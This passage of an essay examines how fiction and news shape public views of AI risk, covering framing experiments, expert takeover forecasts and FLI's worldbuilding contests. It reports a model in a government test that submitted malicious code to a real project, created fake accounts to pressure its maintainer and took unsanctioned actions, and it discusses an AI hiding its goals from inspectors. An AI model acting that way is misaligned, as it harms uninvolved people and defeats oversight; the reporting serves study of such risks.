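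These examples show that people use science fiction to dismiss AI risk, but not how often the tactic works. In the one relevant experiment, by Bingaman and colleagues, pictures of film villains seemed to strengthen a written warning rather than weaken it by making it look ridiculous. The result is weak evidence about officials or scientists, who have more reason to worry about looking foolish.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

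A more serious objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had similar worries. One said that stories about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

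*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into separate claims and finds each doubtful. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and her colleague Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms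 such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. "Capability" is whether people think AI could cause the harm, and "impact" is how significant the harm would be if it happened.

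| What people rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only three of these effects remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests: both increases in the first row and the February increase in the second. The only result that looks like distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in June. In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly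 more worried about other harms.

The experiments tested headlines, not films, so their results may not apply to fiction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a person can become more concerned about two problems at once, while research budgets and parliamentary time are limited. The experiments therefore leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Talk of extinction could still draw these away from other problems, but anyone who argues that it does needs evidence about institutions, because the simpler claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias has failed a large test.

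### How the best estimate has changed

Whether people fear AI too much or too little depends on how large the risk is. In 2018, the Royal Society wrote that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, "if it is ever possible at all". By that standard, someone who expected machines to threaten humanity within a few years was badly misinformed.

Some writers defended a version of this view as recently as December 2025, when *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that existential risk remained speculative because none of its preconditions had appeared. It named two: AI that improves itself and AI that strategically works against people's intentions.

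Seven months later, something at least related to the second happened when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

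No real-world harm resulted, and the conditions were unusual, since the testers had allowed internet access and the model's normal cyber safeguards were off. The model was also trying to complete its exercise, not to seize power. The follow-up experiments are more troubling. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. An AI that deceives people because they are in the way of its assigned goal is much closer to the researchers' account of the risk than to a robot that hates humanity.

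Expert judgements have changed too. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

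Others think this is too high. In a debate published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the same period above 50 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Christiano's, because an intelligence explosion could happen without a takeover. Even Erdil agreed that society needs a serious plan for it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay on responsible scepticism about AI, Williams (2026) likewise says it would be wrong to dismiss the idea of imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans.

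Informed opinion varies widely, but the Royal Society's "decades if not centuries" now lies outside most of it. That removes the main reason to think frightening stories make people too afraid of AI. It doesn't prove that people are too relaxed, because the surveys rarely ask the public for the probabilities that experts give. But where the public's views can be compared with experts', the public seems slow to worry. The Budapest students who had absorbed so much science fiction tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, whereas Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, expects full automation when most of them will still be of working age.

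## Can hopeful stories correct the bias?

The students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in Budapest could describe an AI disaster in detail, but most had little to say about a good future with AI. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held a contest for descriptions of such futures. It offered prizes for worldbuilding, the practice in fiction and film of inventing a detailed, consistent setting with its own history, technology and institutions. Contestants had to imagine the real world in 2045, some years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at every intellectual task.

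The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* started from the premise that media depictions of the future were "overwhelmingly dystopian". That is too strong for films about AI, in which the machines seldom win. But a film in which people defeat a machine doesn't show what living well with one would be like, so the institute could be right that something was missing even if it overestimated the share of dystopias.

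In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute listed four goals: to encourage people to think more positively about the future, and to find ideas for its policy work, collaborators outside its usual circle and better ways to talk about risk. The last goal came from a worry about its own warnings. Vivid pictures of disaster can make people react to the possibility of harm, however improbable, and reject a technology outright. The usual remedy is to pair a warning with something positive, but the institute had few good futures to describe.

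### The rules and the prizes

Every entry had to accept the same assumptions about 2045:

- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is progressing fast, and AI is changing one industry after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising.
- Humanity has avoided large wars and other worldwide disasters.
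- Life in 2045 isn't dystopian, and the outlook is good.

Each entry included a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for each year, and two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words each that followed someone through a day in 2045. Contestants also answered 14 questions, such as how their world had kept AGI under control, how it had avoided an arms race and how long its richest and poorest people lived. Finally, they made a picture, video, piece of music or other non-text work.

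In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Aguirre, an organiser, explained the reason for so much detail. It is easy to say that the future will have self-driving cars, but a writer who puts a character in one has to decide who owns it and whether it spies on its passenger.

The institute advertised a purse of $100,000, but technology24foryou's *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), a repost of an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives a figure of up to $140,000. The difference probably comes from a bonus for teams. There was one prize of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, and the judges could add up to five more of $2,000. The prizes would total at most $70,000 if individuals won them all, or $140,000 if teams of five did, because a team of five received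 double. The advertised $100,000 looks like a rounded estimate, since nobody could know the total in advance.

The contest drew 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists, and the public had a month to comment before the final ranking.

### How the winning worlds keep AGI safe

"To Light", by Mako Yass of Auckland, won first place. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), part of a podcast series about the winning entries, describes a 2045 in which dove-shaped drones hand out a pill that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. Wealth is almost equally distributed, and some people have moved to vast structures around the sun.

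Yass's safety plan is to find out what an AI predicts before anyone releases it. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview with him, researchers discover that a new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. Yass hopes the shock of such a finding would lead to a global alliance that would build a safe AGI under tight security.

Yass himself has pointed out a serious weakness in this plan. An AI that foresaw the inspection could fill most of its mind with harmless thoughts for the researchers to read and hide its real goal in a much smaller part. He didn't know how to prevent this. A reassuring result would therefore not show that a system was safe, but he still thinks the tests are worth running, because they would only need to expose a dangerous system some of the time to alarm world leaders.

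"Core Central" shared second place. Its seven authors were Cambridge researchers, and five of them worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose announcement, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), calls the world "Meraki". Three of them were from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Royal Society's partner in the 2018 report, though none of the seven had written that report. In this world, a supercomputer under Antarctica runs Core Central, an AGI that directs smaller systems for each continent and region. Most people hardly notice it and deal instead with cheerful "Avatars", which work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

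Two things keep this system safe. Funding for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rises sharply from the late 2020s. A United Nations agency then employs humans and Avatars to check that Core Central considers values from many cultures. The weak point is that an AI system created the agency, and some of its inspectors are in constant contact with the system they inspect.

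The team chose a single AGI because two that both aimed to help humanity could still differ slightly over how best to do it, and that difference could become a power struggle with people caught between them. They explain this in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about their world, where they also acknowledge that so much centralisation could lead to totalitarianism.

"Hall of Mirrors", a third-place entry by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, is much less cheerful. Limited AI systems have split society into separate media bubbles, and most office workers spend their days on office politics and then recover with AI therapists. Food and energy are plentiful, and medicine is better. The only AGI, called Siren, stays in quarantine at Google DeepMind. It composes music, but even its listeners have to be screened first and monitored afterwards. Vassar thinks that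 giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately.

All three worlds work only if nobody builds a rival AGI. In Yass's world, an alliance prevents it. In the Cambridge team's, the system is so useful that countries choose to join, and in the Vassar team's, nobody but DeepMind has the funding. Several companies are now competing to build AGI, so the absence of a rival is the part of each story that most needs explaining.

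### Playing on easy mode

The rules required contestants to assume that AGI had turned out well. The entries show what success might look like, but the number of hopeful entries is not evidence about how likely success is. Several critics went further in the comments on the launch post, arguing that these stories could actively mislead people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster, compared the contest to asking for hopeful stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have imagined a less infectious and less deadly virus, better masks and more obedient citizens. A government that planned from those stories might have chosen lockdowns strict enough to do great economic damage but too weak to stop the virus. In the same way, a contestant who needs a happy ending may set the variables to what Kokotajlo called "easy mode", assuming that alignment is easy or that AI improves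 slowly, though wanting these things doesn't make them true.

He had no objection to hope, but he advised starting from realistic background conditions and then showing what people could do to reach a good result, however hard it would be. One of the organisers agreed that good outcomes due to human choices were more interesting than those due to luck, and promised to consider changing the rules. The institute also added a note explaining that the assumptions were meant to make contestants work out how the world had avoided wars and catastrophes.

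Other critics thought the rules contradicted each other. If superintelligence follows AGI within a couple of years, they argued, it is hard to believe that the world would still have the same three great powers five years later. The organiser replied that very fast progress wasn't guaranteed, and that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about a 20 per cent chance that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years. That makes the scenario possible, but the forecasters thought a faster change about four times as likely.

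The commenter Czynski went further, calling it harmful to choose real projects on the basis of "fictional evidence". This is Yudkowsky's objection to arguing from *The Terminator*, and it applies equally to pleasant stories.

Some contestants shared these doubts. Jackson Wagner, a finalist, describes his world in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* as one where governments use prediction markets and other reforms to make wiser decisions, and so are ready to handle AI. He later admitted in the launch post's comments that he had made the reforms look effortless, although he considered them a long shot. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on "Hall of Mirrors", Vassar more bluntly called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to survive. His best guess was that humanity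 would survive because AGI would come much more slowly. Many expert forecasts have since shifted towards an earlier arrival.

Wagner also noticed that many of the entries were surprisingly gloomy. Their writers worried about familiar problems like giant corporations and the climate, but often didn't seem to realise that alignment was hard. If his impression is right, asking for hopeful stories did not correct people's picture of AI risk.

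The organisers defended the contest by arguing that a society needs goals as well as warnings. Aguirre compared this to raising a child. Parents have to imagine possible accidents, but if they imagined nothing else, they would never think about what they wanted for the child. He expected the real 2045 to differ from every entry, but thought people with a goal would still end up closer to it than people without one. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, said the institute was "not trying to push utopia".

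Aguirre could also point to a practical result. At a 2019 meeting with similar rules, participants imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. The idea led to two published papers. This is reasonable evidence that worldbuilding helps specialists think of new policies, but not that reading the results gives anyone else a more accurate view of AI.

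### From hope back to warning

The institute had hoped to pass the winning worlds to storytellers who could reach a wider public. Its main product was the podcast series, which began in September 2023 and covered eight winning entries. On the hosting site Zencastr, the episodes about "To Light", "Core Central" and "Hall of Mirrors" had 78, 33 and 31 plays a year or two after their release. Those counts probably leave out people who listened or watched elsewhere, but there is no evidence that the audience came close to that of a Hollywood film.

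A second project was aimed at television. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which the organisation Hollywood, Health and Society ran with the institute and the Writers Guild of America East. Writers had to submit the first episode of a series set in a future that most people would want to live in, and the script had to explain how the world got there. This was a better answer to the commercial problem the Royal Society had identified, because the contest asked for scripts, which a studio can film, rather than a timeline with 14 questionnaire answers. The literary problem of finding enough conflict for a whole series remained.

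Two years later, the Future of Life Institute asked for the opposite kind of story. Entries to its 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, had to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. According to the brief, if people create agents more capable than themselves in every way, "humanity should expect to lose control by default". The institute received more than 180 entries. It had planned five prizes of $10,000 but added a grand prize of $20,000 for Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*.

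Shepherd's short film is set in the writers' room of a television series. The writers must make a superintelligent AI the villain of the next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out how and why it would become one. The film deals with the gap between Skynet and the risk that researchers describe. Another winner, Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, also has no robot army. A president announces a plan to great applause, and the people who must carry it out wonder what all the new data centres are for and why nobody is allowed to ask.

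The change of direction is consistent with the institute's earlier position, because it had never claimed that people feared AI too much. In 2022 it objected that people had no good future to aim for, and in 2024 that public debate rarely touched on what superintelligence would mean. Both contests tried to replace vague or borrowed images with more carefully reasoned ones. The best-known attempt to counter dystopian fiction came from people who think the danger is real, so it gives little support to anyone who wants cheerful stories because they think the danger is imaginary.

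### Who benefits from optimism?

Other sponsors have simpler reasons to prefer hopeful stories. Google sells AI and has put money into films that portray it less darkly. A company like this gains customers and may face fewer regulations if people worry less about AI, so it has a reason to choose comforting stories whether or not they are accurate. The films can still be good and truthful, and audiences may well want a change from killer robots.

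One of the "Core Central" authors said on the podcast that optimism about AI has become associated with a certain kind of Silicon Valley libertarianism, which has "given optimism a bad name" because it offers everyone the same future. The author wanted many different visions. This is close to the Royal Society's view that public narratives should be more varied, not controlled.

The institute also had an interest, since it wanted its warnings to be more persuasive. However, it took entries from 44 countries, gave prizes to worlds that contradict one another and told podcast listeners that it didn't endorse the winning worlds. A collection like that is harder to use as advertising than a set of films chosen by one company.

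### Has anyone measured the effect?

The published results of the 2022 contest give the number of entrants, but nobody appears to have tested whether the winning entries changed what readers or listeners believed. The closest recent evidence concerns news articles. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany in August 2025 that compared articles emphasising progress with articles emphasising risk.

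In the first, 862 adults read about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. With the plain description, people who read the progress version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale. This advantage almost disappeared with the other descriptions. The team's estimates imply a gain of 0.03 points for the warm chatbot and a loss of 0.05 for the precise one.

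In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The tone of the article had no significant direct effect on their trust in the chatbot. The progress version made people less afraid, and people who were less afraid trusted the chatbot slightly more, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points. Hope did not explain the effect on trust in either experiment, which counts against the theory that depictions of good futures work by making people hopeful.

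These effects are modest, like the effect of the "social progress" text in the earlier American experiment. Silva Luna and colleagues also had no neutral article for comparison, so the progress version could have raised trust or the risk version could have lowered it. Exploring an imagined world for an hour might affect people more than reading a short article, or it might affect them less because they know the world is invented. Even if a hopeful article makes someone trust a medical chatbot more, that person could still be badly wrong about the chance of an AI catastrophe.
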